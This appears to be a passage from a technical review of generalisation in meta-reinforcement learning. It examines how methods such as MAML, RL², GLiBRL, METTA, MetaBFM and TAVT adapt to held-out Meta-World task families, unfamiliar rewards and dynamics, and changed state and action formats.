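MAML with V1, MAML with V2 and RL² with V2 did not differ statistically on either ML10 or ML45, but RL² with V1 did much worse. This is probably because RL² feeds the previous reward into its network, and an input that can jump from 0 to 1,200 makes training unstable. MAML uses rewards only to compute policy updates, after subtracting a fitted estimate of the expected return, which keeps the numbers small.

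The weak run of RL² matched its results in the original publication, so some of the early evidence that RL² could not learn new skills was probably an effect of the scale of its inputs. The finding also removes any reason to rank RL² above MAML on ML10, where the 2021 table puts it about four percentage points ahead. A test with five held-out families and ten seeds can miss a real difference between methods, but a gap of that size should not be treated as evidence of one.

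Success rates in the rerun were still modest, even with the adaptation episodes and a consistent reward. *Meta-World+* concludes that meta-RL methods struggle more with the non-parametric variation in ML10 and ML45 than with the parametric variation in ML1, and recommends benchmarks that fill the gap between these two kinds of variation.

### One average, family by family

With only five held-out families, an average can hide which ones the agent succeeded on. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, reports a separate score for each. He trained MAML for 300 outer-loop updates, each using 20 sampled tasks, and tested it on the held-out families, where it succeeded on 13.2% of attempts on average. The table sets each held-out family beside the training family it most resembles.

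| Held-out family | Success | Most similar training family | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| door-close | 42% | door-open | 80% |
| sweep-into | 20% | sweep | 25% |
| drawer-open | 4% | drawer-close | 55% |
| shelf-place | 0% | – | – |
| lever-pull | 0% | – | – |

Door-close accounts for 8.4 of the 13.2 percentage points in the mean success rate, and sweep-into accounts for another 4. The other three families average 1.3%. Success on 13.2% of attempts in every family would give the same mean, but would be much better evidence of a general ability to learn new skills.

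Atamuradov attributes the two successes to shared mechanics. An agent that has practised opening a door has learned to find a door and move it on its hinge. A shared object is not enough, however, since the agent closed drawers in more than half of its attempts but almost never opened one. *Meta-World+* groups the skills by the contact they need, which offers an explanation. Closing a door or a drawer takes only a push, while opening a drawer takes a grasp and a pull. The agent may have transferred a push to door-close and had no suitable movement to transfer to drawer-open.

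Door-close may also just be easy, since many clumsy movements will shut a door. Success rates before adaptation and after training from scratch would help distinguish the two explanations. Atamuradov does compare MAML's returns with those of an untrained network on four of the held-out families, over one to three gradient steps. On lever-pull, MAML barely beat the untrained network. On door-close, it improved slowly and was still improving at the third step. On drawer-open and shelf-place, the first step helped, but later steps added little or lowered returns.

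On the shelf-place task, the agent showed weak transfer when scored by return but none when scored by success. Its return rose after one update, yet it never put the object on the shelf. It might have moved the gripper closer to the object, for instance, which would increase the reward but not the success score.

Early in meta-training, success was higher on the held-out families than on the training families. Held-out success then levelled off and fell slightly, while training success climbed to 21.0%. A maximum success rate would have reflected the earlier peak, which is one reason why 13.2% is so far below the 31.6% reported for the same method in the 2021 table. Another is that the agent had less practice. Based on the sampling Atamuradov describes, it had about 9 million steps of experience before its updates and perhaps as many again after them, compared with 300 million in the benchmark's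 own experiments.

The study is small, with episodes of at most 150 steps. It does not report the number of seeds and lists only eight of ML10's ten training families. The scores for those eight average 25.4%, which does not match the reported 21.0%. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the differences between families are large enough to remain clear despite a good deal of noise.

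### GLiBRL and exact task inference

One response to poor results on new families is to improve how the agent infers the task. PEARL and VariBAD train a network to approximate the distribution over possible tasks, and the approximation can be poor. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, avoid it by choosing a model simple enough for Bayes' rule to have an exact solution. Their method, GLiBRL, assumes that the reward on any task is a weighted sum of learned features plus noise:

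$$r = \varphi(s,a,s')^{\top} w + \varepsilon.$$

The network $\varphi$ turns each transition into a list of features. Meta-training fits this network across all training tasks, and it stays fixed at test time. Only the weights $w$ differ from task to task, so adapting to a new task means estimating $w$. Suppose the rows of the matrix $C$ hold the features of the transitions so far, and $\mathbf{r}$ holds the rewards. The best estimate is then

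$$m' = (C^{\top}C + \Xi)^{-1}(C^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \Xi m),$$

where $m$ is the estimate before any data and $\Xi$ says how firmly the agent holds it. With no data, $m'$ equals $m$. As transitions accumulate, the term $C^{\top}C$ grows and the estimate moves towards the weights that fit the observed rewards best. A similar model predicts the next state. GLiBRL also estimates the amount of noise $\varepsilon$, which related methods had assumed to be known. The policy receives the estimated weights, in a rescaled form, along with the current state.

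The inference is exact only under the model's assumptions. If no weighted sum of features learned from pushing and grasping can express the reward for pulling a lever, no amount of data will give the policy an accurate representation of that task.

You and Kurniawati used the V2 rewards and ten seeds, and trained for 20 million steps on ML10 and 50 million on ML45. They scored agents without any adaptation beforehand, although GLiBRL updates its estimate at every step of the scored episode. GLiBRL had the highest aggregate success of eight methods on the held-out families of both benchmarks. They reran three of the seven rival methods and took published results for the others. *Meta-World+* advises against copying scores, but here every method had at least used the same version of the rewards.

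GLiBRL's lead was uneven across the held-out task families. You and Kurniawati ranked seven of the methods on each family throughout training, with 1 as the best rank. On ML10, GLiBRL averaged 1.48 on door-close and 1.76 on drawer-open but only 4.43 on sweep-into. Averaged over the five families, MAML ranked slightly better than GLiBRL, at 2.25 against 2.50. On ML45, GLiBRL had the best average rank, 2.32 against MAML's 2.48, largely because it did well on locking and unlocking doors. On box-close and hand-insert, it ranked in the middle or lower.

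In the shelf-place family, five of the seven methods had exactly the same average rank, and in bin-picking six did, as would be expected if those methods never succeeded during training. Better task inference seems to have raised success on skills where some method was already making progress, but done little for the hardest ones.

### METTA and a memory that trains during the test

*METTA*, from October 2026, reports much higher success, exceeding 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45. Like MetODS, it stores what it learns about a task in weights that change at every step, but it trains those weights by gradient descent while the agent acts.

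The memory is a small network $f_W$ with weights $W$. At each step the agent combines the current state with its previous action and reward, and computes three vectors from them: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It then changes the memory's weights so that the key produces the value more closely:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2,$$

with the gradient taken at $W_{t-1}$ and a learned step size $\eta_t$. Finally it reads from the updated memory by computing $f_{W_t}(q_t)$. Through this pair of operations the agent can store, say, that a handle did not move when the gripper pressed it from above, and retrieve the fact when it returns to the handle. The outer loop learns how to form the three vectors and which weights the memory starts from.

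These weights return to their starting values at the beginning of each episode. To carry information between episodes, METTA saves one summary vector at the end of each. In later episodes, an attention layer computes how relevant each saved vector is to the present situation and combines the saved vectors with the current memory's output. The policy acts on the result and the current state.

Switching off the memory updates barely changed success on the held-out ML10 families, so the ML10 results give little support to the paper's claim that the updates help the agent adapt to unseen families. Without updates, the memory can't record anything during an episode, so the agent was working from its latest observation and the summaries of earlier episodes. The same change caused a large drop in a maze with rare rewards. In the ML1 pushing family, where the goal is hidden, the version without updates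 started much lower and had not caught up after 25 episodes.

*METTA* attributes the contrast to what the agent can see. In its ML10 and ML45 experiments, the state includes the goal's coordinates, so the agent only has to identify the task family, which the paper argues is easy once the agent has learned the families. But this argument applies better to the training families than to the held-out ones, which the agent has had no chance to learn.

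The summaries of earlier episodes did matter, since a version of METTA trained without them stayed at about 30% on the held-out ML10 families. This is the best evidence in the paper that the agent learns something about a new skill from experience, because positions can change between episodes of a trial and only the family stays the same. However, the comparison is between two separately trained agents, and a curve of one agent's success from its first to its twenty-fifth episode on each held-out family would be more direct evidence.

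*METTA* gives an average success rate but no scores for separate families. If the five families count equally, complete success on two gives only 40%, so an average above 50% requires some success on at least three. In ML10, at least one of these must be drawer-open, shelf-place or lever-pull. METTA's result therefore can't come only from the two look-alike families that supplied nearly all of MAML's success in Atamuradov's study.

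### Opposite results on ML45

A month later, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reported a failure on the same benchmark. Its agent, MetaBFM, combines meta-RL with training that needs no rewards. It came close to perfect scores on six ML1 families and matched a standard meta-RL agent on the 45 training families of ML45. On the five held-out families it failed to generalise, both when it followed rewards as in ordinary meta-RL and when it estimated the reward function from experience. The experiments differ in more than the method:

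| | GLiBRL | METTA | MetaBFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ML45 families | Highest aggregate of eight methods | Over 50% success | Failed to generalise |
| Goal position | Hidden by default in the version used | Visible | Hidden |
| Training data | 50 million steps of its own experience | Its own experience | Recordings of an earlier meta-RL agent, then its own experience |
| Episodes | Scored with no prior adaptation | 5 per training trial, up to 25 in testing | 2 per training trial |
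| Robot arm | Sawyer | Sawyer | Franka Panda |

The most important difference is probably that METTA's input includes the place where the object should end up, while MetaBFM has to discover this as well as the skill. In many families, moving the object towards the given coordinates is most of the solution. An agent could learn that policy from 45 training families and apply it to a new one without learning anything during the test. This would be robustness rather than transferability, and it would explain why METTA's memory updates made so little difference on ML10. It would not explain why the episode summaries helped, so METTA probably also learns something during the test.

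The sources disagree about whether the goal is normally visible to the agent. *METTA* describes a visible goal as the usual convention for ML10 and ML45, while *Meta-World+* says the benchmark sets the goal coordinates to zero in all meta-RL settings. *METTA* used a visible goal for every method it compared, so its lead over those methods stands. A paper that reports held-out success without saying whether the goal was visible omits what may be the most important detail.

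MetaBFM's shorter trials could also contribute. METTA trained on trials of five 500-step episodes, and MetaBFM on trials of two 250-step episodes, which gave it a fifth as many steps to explore an unfamiliar object. MetaBFM's training data also began with recordings of another agent performing tasks from the training families. This shortened training but may have made the agent more dependent on familiar skills. A shortage of goal variations is a less likely cause, because MetaBFM trained on 100 in each family, 4,500 in all.

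The most informative single experiment would be to run METTA on ML45 with the goal hidden. If its success rate stayed near 50%, the result could be attributed to the method. If the rate collapsed, both papers' results would indicate that agents do not yet learn new manipulation skills from reward alone, even after practising 45 others. MetaBFM did learn to move its gripper to hidden points in all 50 environments, including the held-out ones. Unfamiliar objects on the table therefore did not prevent it from adapting, and the difficulty seems to lie in producing an unfamiliar manipulation.

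### What never changes

Even a perfect score on ML45 would leave several kinds of novelty untested. Every state in the benchmark is a list of 39 numbers in a fixed order. The first four give the gripper's position and how far it is open. The next 14 give the positions and orientations of up to two objects, with zeros for the second if a task has only one. The same 18 numbers follow for the previous step, and the last three are for the goal. Every action is a list of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it.

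A new family therefore has a new reward and new transitions, such as a lever that turns where a drawer would slide, but the format of its states and actions stays the same. The fifth number in the state is always a coordinate of the first object, and the first number in the action always moves the gripper along the same axis. The states do not describe an object's shape, so the agent can tell a door handle from a block only by where they are and how they move when pushed.

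The rewards also share a common form. *Meta-World* builds its V2 rewards from components for reaching, grasping and placing, keeps them between 0 and 10, and gives 10 only when the task is solved. An agent can learn this scheme in training and use it on any held-out family. ML10 and ML45 do not test agents on rewards with a different structure, such as one that stays at zero until the task is complete.

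*Meta-World+* suggests adding robots with different bodies to future benchmarks. MetaBFM uses the same Franka arm in training and testing, so it does not test whether an agent can adapt to a new body. An agent that solved all five held-out families with one arm might fail with another that had an extra joint.

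## Unseen rewards and unseen transitions

A task can have states and actions in a familiar format but still be new to an agent because its reward function or transitions are unfamiliar. For a walking robot, a request to crouch changes the reward function, while stepping onto ice changes the transitions. The robot can detect ice without any reward, because ice changes the effect of every movement. The request to crouch changes only the reward, so the robot has to infer from the reward alone that its usual behaviour is no longer right for the task.

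### Why an agent can receive a reward and not follow it

RL² receives its previous reward as an input at every step, so it has the information needed to detect a new reward function. Whether it uses that information depends on the training tasks, because the outer loop reinforces only those responses to reward that raise returns on them.

Suppose an agent trains on thousands of robot bodies and always earns its reward by walking forwards. The best behaviour varies only with the body, because the reward function stays the same. Low rewards during training therefore mean only that the gait needs correcting. If a test task rewards walking backwards, the forward gait earns little, and the agent may respond as it did in training, by trying to improve that gait.

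Training on several reward functions teaches the network to tell those functions apart, but doesn't prepare it for one outside the set. Under Bayes' rule, a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If an agent has learned well that goals appear in only three quadrants of a plane, it will interpret rewards from a goal in the fourth as coming from the familiar goal that fits them best. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* attributes the overfitting of ordinary meta-RL to such a narrow prior. The paper's method, MetaBFM, can infer rewards with a much broader prior.

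### Learning policies before the reward is known

MetaBFM builds on behaviour foundation models (BFMs), which train without task reward. A BFM learns a family of policies, each suited to a different made-up reward function. At test time, it finds the made-up function that best matches the rewards it receives and follows the corresponding policy.

This requires a compact description of many reward functions. A network $\phi$ turns each state into a list of features, and a list of weights $z$ of the same length, the task vector, defines a reward:

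$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} z.$$

A small grid could have one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The task vector would then list the reward in each cell.

A second network learns successor features, which are the discounted features the agent can expect to meet if it takes action $a$ now and then follows the policy $\pi_z$ for task vector $z$:

$$\psi(s,a,z) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

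In the grid, these are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each cell. Multiplying visits by rewards gives the value of the action:

$$Q_{\text{SF}}(s,a,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^{\top} z.$$

If an action leads to 2, 3 and 5 expected visits to cells with rewards of −1, 0 and 4 respectively, its value is 18. Training samples many task vectors and adjusts the policy to choose high-value actions for each, so it needs no rewards from the environment.

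On a new task, the agent records states $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$ and looks for the task vector that fits them best:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^{\top} z\big)^2.$$

This is linear regression, which doesn't favour reward functions from training. GLiBRL also estimates reward weights by regression, but it learns its features from the training rewards and trains its policy only on the training tasks.

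BFMs originally needed a large reward-labelled dataset for this regression. MetaBFM adopts a later technique, OptiBFM, which uses only the rewards the agent collects during the test. OptiBFM keeps a probability distribution over $z$, and the agent acts on a new sample from it at every step. This is posterior sampling, as in PEARL, except that PEARL keeps each sample for a whole episode.

In this approach, the features depend only on the state, so they cannot express a reward that depends on the actions, as a reward for saving energy might. The agent also needs experience of the states where the new reward is available, because its successor features are unreliable in states it has not visited.

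### Estimating the dynamics and choosing a setting

An ordinary BFM assumes a single environment. If wind or body shape changes between tasks, its policy is a compromise that may suit none of them. MetaBFM therefore adds a learned estimate of the dynamics, $\tilde{c}_t$, which a transformer computes at every step from the states and actions so far.

This estimate is trained by predicting an encoding of the next state from the current encoding and action, and by predicting the action from the encodings before and after it. Both predictions are easier for a network that has identified the wind or the body, and only $\tilde{c}_t$ carries enough history to identify them. The BFM then takes the state and $\tilde{c}_t$ together as its input.

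BFMs also need broad experience, and they gather it poorly when they collect their own data. In standard simulated control tasks, BFMs trained on their own experience did significantly worse than BFMs trained on existing exploratory datasets. MetaBFM addresses this with a second value estimate, $Q_R$, which predicts future amounts of the mixture

$$(1-\beta)\, r_{\text{i}} + \beta\, r_{\text{e}}.$$

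Here $r_{\text{e}}$ is the task's own reward. The exploration bonus $r_{\text{i}}$ is high in situations that are new within the current trial and after steps that the dynamics model predicted badly. The policy maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\, Q_R.$$

Training varies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and gives their values to the policy, so that one network can behave in several ways:

| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | What the agent does |
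|---|---|---|---|
| Following rewards | 1 | 1 | Acts as an ordinary meta-RL agent |
| Exploring | 1 | 0 | Seeks new states and informative transitions |
| Inferring rewards | 0 | 0 | Estimates $z$ from rewards and follows the matching policy |

Users can also change the settings during a trial. In a five-by-five grid with rare rewards, an agent that explored in early episodes and then switched to inference did better than one that used inference throughout. But the best settings depend on whether the new task resembles the training tasks, which the user may not know. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that choosing them in real use may require validation tasks or an automatic rule.

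### From coloured grids to crouching robots

The first experiments used ColorGrid, in which the agent has to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. The agent observes a scrambled version of its position, so moving to a neighbouring cell can make its observed position jump across the grid. A hidden rearrangement of the cells defines each environment, and a hidden list of cell values defines each reward function.

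This design allowed the number of training environments and the number of training rewards to vary separately. On nine-by-nine grids, with six episodes of 80 steps to adapt, a version of RL² generalised well only after training on many environments and many rewards. A standard BFM adapted to new rewards in a single environment but collapsed when it trained on more than one. MetaBFM avoided RL²'s overfitting by inferring rewards when training rewards were few, and matched the meta-RL baseline by following the training rewards when they were plentiful.

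The held-out rewards in ColorGrid come from the same random distribution as the training rewards, so the experiment measures how many examples a method needs. The navigation problem with wind is more relevant to transfer outside the training distribution. The agent moves a point by at most 0.1 along each axis per step, while a hidden wind pushes it by up to 0.08. The goal lies on a circle of radius 1 around the starting point, and training uses 80 winds and 80 goals, none of them in the upper-left quadrant.

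MetaBFM nearly matched the meta-RL baseline on goals in the familiar quadrants. When it used successor features, it did much better than the baseline on goals in the missing quadrant. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training trials had lasted only three.

This is a fairly mild form of novelty. The reward has the same formula for every goal, and the missing quadrant has training goals on either side. The new goals lie outside the region that the training goals enclose, but by at most about 0.3 of the circle's radius. This makes it more notable that ordinary meta-RL adapted so poorly.

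The walker experiment tested the agent on some rewards that conflicted with what it had practised. The agent trained on 10,000 versions of a simulated two-legged robot, which differed in geometry, joint range, motor damping and ground friction. The only task reward was for walking forwards at 1 metre per second or more with the torso above 1.2 metres. The test used new versions of the robot and six rewards: one for walking, two for the related tasks of standing and running, and three for tasks that required different behaviour, such as crouching with the torso between 0.6 and 0.9 metres.

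Ordinary meta-RL failed to follow the new reward on the three different tasks (crouching, crouch-walking and walking backwards). A lack of feedback is unlikely to explain this, because slowing down alone would have raised the reward for walking backwards. The factor for that task is 0 at a forward speed of 1 metre per second, 0.5 at rest and 1 at the same speed backwards. MetaBFM's inference setting kept improving well past the two episodes of its training trials. It had a broader range of behaviour, but on forward walking it was noticeably weaker than following rewards.

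Returns that rise with experience on an unfamiliar reward are direct evidence of transferability. However, MetaBFM had two advantages over the baseline in this comparison. It could infer new rewards, and its exploration bonus and made-up rewards had given it an incentive to try postures that the walking reward discouraged.

An experiment in the ML45 environments of *Meta-World* separates the two advantages by comparing settings of a single trained network. The task was to move the gripper to a hidden point, with other objects on the table. At distance $d$ metres from the target, the reward per step was $10\max(0, 1 - d/1.2)$, or 20 within 5 cm. In the inference setting, success kept rising well after the second episode. In the reward-following and exploration settings, it stayed near chance. All the settings shared the same training experience, so the difference must come from how the agent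 used the reward.

Reaching a hidden point is also one of ML45's 45 training families, with a slightly different reward. The reward-following agent had therefore practised the skill but did not use it when the table held an object such as a drawer. It had probably learned to associate particular objects with particular tasks. This result comes from one training run, whereas the ColorGrid, wind and walker results are averages over at least three.

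The targets all lay near points that the gripper had visited while exploring the same environment, so the new reward required only familiar movements. The five held-out manipulation families on which MetaBFM failed may require movements the agent had never produced. The evidence for MetaBFM is therefore strongest for new rewards that require behaviour the agent has already experienced.

### A humanoid in unfamiliar wind and gravity

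*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also tested the dynamics estimate without MetaBFM's exploration and reward-following parts. A simulated humanoid robot had to reproduce human movements from a 4.6-hour collection of recordings. The error below is the average distance between the robot's joints and their target positions.

| Training | Error, dynamics in range | Error, dynamics out of range |
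|---|---|---|
| Wind and gravity not varied | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Wind and gravity varied | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with a dynamics estimate | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Within the training range, varied training raised the error by 15.5 points, and the dynamics estimate then lowered it by 11.2. But outside that range, varied training lowered the error by 43.1 points, and the estimate lowered it by only another 5.7.

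Most of the improvement outside the training range therefore came from practice in varied conditions, which may have taught the robot to move robustly without identifying the wind. The estimate helped mainly with the kinds of dynamics the robot had already encountered. The scores also don't show whether tracking improved as the robot gained experience in the new conditions.

### Between the training values and beyond them

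The humanoid results group all out-of-range conditions together. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* lets readers compare interpolation with extrapolation across nine families of simulated robot tasks. Its agents learn offline, from recorded data instead of their own practice.

The offline data for each task comes from an agent that was learning that task, so a network can often identify the task from the actions alone. This shortcut fails at test time, when the agent chooses its own actions. The task vector should instead describe how the environment responds to actions.

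To encourage this, the study trains the network that produces the task vector $z$ together with a model that predicts several steps ahead. The model works on a learned encoding $x$ of the state. It starts from the true encoding, and each later prediction builds on the one before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \Big( \big\lVert D(\hat{x}_{t+h}, a_{t+h}, z) - x_{t+h+1} \big\rVert^2 + \big( \hat{R}(\hat{x}_{t+h}, a_{t+h}, z) - r_{t+h} \big)^2 \Big).$$

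$D$ predicts the next encoding and $\hat{R}$ predicts the reward, over $H = 5$ steps. If $z$ omits the robot's mass, the prediction errors accumulate over these steps, and training corrects $z$. A second, contrastive loss pushes the vectors of different tasks apart.

The study also derives a bound that suggests why unfamiliar transitions may be more damaging than unfamiliar rewards. If the model's rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon^R$ and its transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon^P$, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

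$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the multipliers are 100 for reward errors and 9,900 for transition errors. A wrong reward affects one step, but a wrong transition takes the prediction to the wrong state and affects everything after it. This is a worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller.

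Each family had 20 training tasks, ten test tasks in the training range and ten outside it. The scores below are average returns over six seeds from the first episode on each task, during which the agent updates $z$ at every step. The last column is calculated from the reported returns.

| Robot and what varies | New values | In range | Out of range | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | Between | 706 | 756 | +7% |
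| Finger, speed | Between | 943 | 948 | +1% |
| Walker, speed | Between | 786 | 773 | −2% |
| Hopper, body mass | Beyond | 566 | 583 | +3% |
| Cheetah, torso length and speed | Beyond | 935 | 866 | −7% |
| Finger, link length and speed | Beyond | 972 | 887 | −9% |
| Walker, torso length and speed | Beyond | 937 | 788 | −16% |
| Walker, friction | Beyond | 578 | 474 | −18% |
| Ant, direction | Beyond, as classified | 756 | 411 | −46% |

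Interpolation barely lowered returns, even across wide gaps in the training range. The cheetah trained on target speeds from −2 to 2 and from 6 to 10 in either direction, and was tested on speeds between 2 and 6. Extrapolation usually lowered returns, by 7% to 18%, but the hopper did no worse with masses outside its training range.

The ant result should not count as extrapolation, because the study's listed training directions, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, already cover the full circle. The supposedly new directions, from $\pi$ to $1.5\pi$, repeat part of it. Either the published ranges contain a mistake or something other than unfamiliar directions caused the largest fall in the table.

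Three of the extrapolating families change the reward and the transitions at once, so only mass and friction test new transitions alone. Their results differ, and the friction result may partly reflect difficulty, since some of the new surfaces were more slippery than any in training. The study reports no score for an agent trained on the out-of-range values, which would have shown how much return was achievable.

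The friction results also show that a task vector that is better within the training range need not be better outside it. With familiar friction, the method scored 578, while UNICORN-SS, an earlier method that predicts one step at a time, scored 522. With unfamiliar friction, the method scored 474 and UNICORN-SS scored 485, a difference well within the noise. But for the walker with varying torso length and speed, the method kept a clear lead outside the training range, scoring 788 against 658.

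These losses are small compared with those on new kinds of task. The same method, trained offline on *Meta-World*, had a success rate of 83.5% on ML10's training families and 15.0% on the held-out ones. On ML45, the rates were 58.7% and 24.0%.

A second offline study, *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found larger drops in performance than the first. It also trained a predictive model to keep the habits of the data-collecting agents out of the task vector. Its method, MetaSTAR, uses this model to generate imagined experience and lowers the estimated value of actions that the recorded data doesn't support. In online tests, MetaSTAR's return on the ant task fell from 269 on in-distribution directions to 59 on out-of-distribution ones. On a cheetah task with rare rewards, it fell from 269 to 142.

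The method that scored highest in distribution sometimes scored lower than others out of distribution. On a point-navigation task with rare rewards, MetaSTAR scored 36 in distribution and 7 out of distribution, while CORRO, an earlier offline method, scored 17 and 10.

Qian and colleagues report out-of-distribution scores only for new goals, directions and speeds. They also trained a hopper and a walker with varying physical parameters, but tested these only in distribution. Evidence about transitions beyond the training range therefore comes from very few experiments, mainly the humanoid in wind, the hopper and the walker on unfamiliar surfaces.

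### Training on invented tasks

If agents perform well between training values but less well beyond them, one remedy is to add the missing tasks before testing. Kim and colleagues' Task-Aware Virtual Training (TAVT) does this by creating tasks from mixtures of real ones.

TAVT first learns a task vector for each training task, with distances between vectors that match the measured differences in rewards and transitions. It then mixes the vectors of $M$ training tasks:

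$$z^{\alpha} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i z_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i = 1.$$

These weights $\alpha_i$ are random, and a mixing coefficient $\beta$ controls their range. Neither symbol is related to MetaBFM's $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, all weights are positive, so each invented task lies between real ones. Kim and colleagues chose $\beta = 2$, with which a mixture of two tasks can have weights from −0.5 to 1.5, so it can lie beyond either of them.

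A decoder network takes each mixed vector, along with recorded states and actions, and predicts the rewards and next states that would have followed on the invented task. One further loss requires the encoder to recover that vector from the invented data, and another trains the decoder to produce data that a second network cannot distinguish from real recordings. The policy then trains on real and invented tasks together.

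Invented next states caused a problem. Small errors in them led the agent to overestimate the value of its actions, whereas errors in the invented rewards had little effect. This agrees with the bound above, in which transition errors carry the larger multiplier. Kim and colleagues therefore blended each invented next state with the recorded one:

$$\hat{s}'_{\text{reg}} = \epsilon\, \hat{s}' + (1-\epsilon)\, s'.$$

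The best setting was $\epsilon = 0.1$, which makes the next state nine-tenths recorded and one-tenth invented.

They tested goal positions in two *Meta-World* families by dividing the space of goals into 125 small blocks. For interpolation, the agent trained on goals in the outer blocks and was tested on goals in the 27 central blocks. For extrapolation, the agent trained on the central blocks and was tested on the outer ones. The table gives average success over five seeds. LDM is an earlier method that adds invented tasks to VariBAD but invents only their rewards.

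| Test | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, goals between | 86% | 82% | 87% | 96% |
| Reach, goals beyond | 73% | 82% | 79% | 99% |
| Push, goals between | 79% | 83% | 77% | 98% |
| Push, goals beyond | 38% | 65% | 72% | 92% |

TAVT had the highest success rate in every row. Invented tasks don't help automatically. LDM, which trains on them, did better than VariBAD on two tests and worse on the other two, and the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds.

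### Do invented tasks only widen the training distribution?

Sceptics could object that TAVT does not improve transfer at all. If training includes invented versions of the test tasks, those tasks are arguably no longer out of distribution, and success on them is no evidence of success on tasks less like those used in training.

The choice of test tasks supports this objection. In five of the six simulated-robot environments, all test tasks lie between training tasks, so mixing can produce them without extrapolating. The exception is an ant that trained on two directions, 0° and 90°, and was tested at 45°, 135° and 315°. If the task vectors are evenly spaced by angle, mixtures with weights from −0.5 to 1.5 cover every direction from −45° (the same as 315°) to 135°. The two tests that require extrapolation, 135° and 315°, then fall exactly at the limits of the range that mixing can produce.

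The same applies to the robot arm. The test goals are only half a block outside the training region, and invented goals can reach two blocks beyond it if the task vectors are arranged like the goals, as plots of them suggest. The blocks are also small. In the reaching family, the most distant test goal is about 3.4 cm from the training region, and the benchmark typically counts an attempt as successful if it ends within about 5 cm of the goal. An agent could therefore succeed by moving to the nearest point it had practised. RL²'s drop to 38% on pushing shows that even such small changes can make a method fail, but TAVT's 92% doesn't demonstrate long-range extrapolation.

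TAVT had no real experience of the test tasks, so it had to infer what they would be like from the training tasks. In three of the six simulated-robot environments, it performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test tasks. Kim and colleagues tried removing the invented tasks in two environments, and returns fell significantly in both. This gain is useful to a designer who can't build more environments, even if a wider training distribution fully explains it.

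Wider mixtures may also help for reasons besides coverage. Kim and colleagues compared values of $\beta$ in three environments where every test task interpolates between training tasks. Mixtures with $\beta = 1$ already span those test tasks, yet $\beta = 2$ gave better results. The agent also uses invented tasks to decide where to explore, and in the ant's navigation problem, wider mixtures led it to search a larger area before committing to a goal. That could help it identify a task whether or not training had included a similar one.

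Widening the mixtures further, to $\beta = 3$, lowered returns. The ant explored beyond the whole region of possible goals and was less able to tell tasks apart. The useful range of invented tasks is therefore limited, and none of the tests measures how TAVT performs beyond that range.

The objection is hardest to answer for transitions. Kim and colleagues varied transitions only through body mass. They trained on mass multipliers from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5 and tested on values from 0.75 to 2.75, so every test was an interpolation. A robot heavier than any in training would have been a more demanding test. Blending next states would probably have done less to prepare TAVT for it, because nine-tenths of each next state came from a robot of familiar mass.

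## Unseen states and unseen actions

A different body usually changes the format of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a heavier robot or a new reward function does not. The half-cheetah's state is a list of 17 numbers and its action is a list of 6, one for each motor. The ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 27 numbers in its state and 8 in its action. A network built for the half-cheetah cannot process the ant's observations, so it cannot adapt to the ant.

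### Why a new format breaks a trained network

Each unit in the first layer of the cheetah's network computes a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{17} W_{ji}\, x_i.$$

The network has no weights for inputs 18 to 27, and no outputs for the ant's seventh and eighth motors.

One workaround is to build the network with 27 inputs and 8 outputs and fill the cheetah's unused inputs with zeros. The network then runs on both bodies, but what it learned on the cheetah is of little use on the ant. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on inputs that are always zero keep their random starting values. On the ant, those inputs are mostly joint speeds, which the untrained weights turn into noise. The first 17 inputs also change meaning. In the standard versions of these robots, the ninth input is the cheetah's forward speed but one of the ant's joint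 angles. Training on both bodies together would solve these problems for those two, but not for a third body with its own format.

Even when the state and action sizes match, a policy can fail if its inputs arrive in a different order. Suppose a policy balances a pole by pushing with a force equal to the pole's speed plus three times its angle. With an angle of 0.1 and a speed of −0.2, the force is 0.1. If the two inputs are swapped, the same weights give −0.5, a hard push in the wrong direction. Seventeen inputs have about 356 trillion possible orders, so an agent can't train on them all.

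New states and actions can therefore mean several different things:

| Change | Example | Effect on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| New values of known variables | A gripper reaches a part of the table it never visited in training | Runs, and every input keeps its meaning |
| New observation format | 27 numbers instead of 17, or the same 17 in another order | Cannot run if the size changes, and misreads its inputs if the order changes |
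| Relabelled actions | The buttons for left and right swap places | Runs, but chooses the wrong actions |
| Additional actions | 50 slot machines instead of 20 | Has no outputs for the extra actions |

An agent with memory could in principle discover from experience that two buttons had swapped places. But if the buttons never moved during meta-training, checking for a swap would not have increased reward, so the outer loop would not have favoured it.

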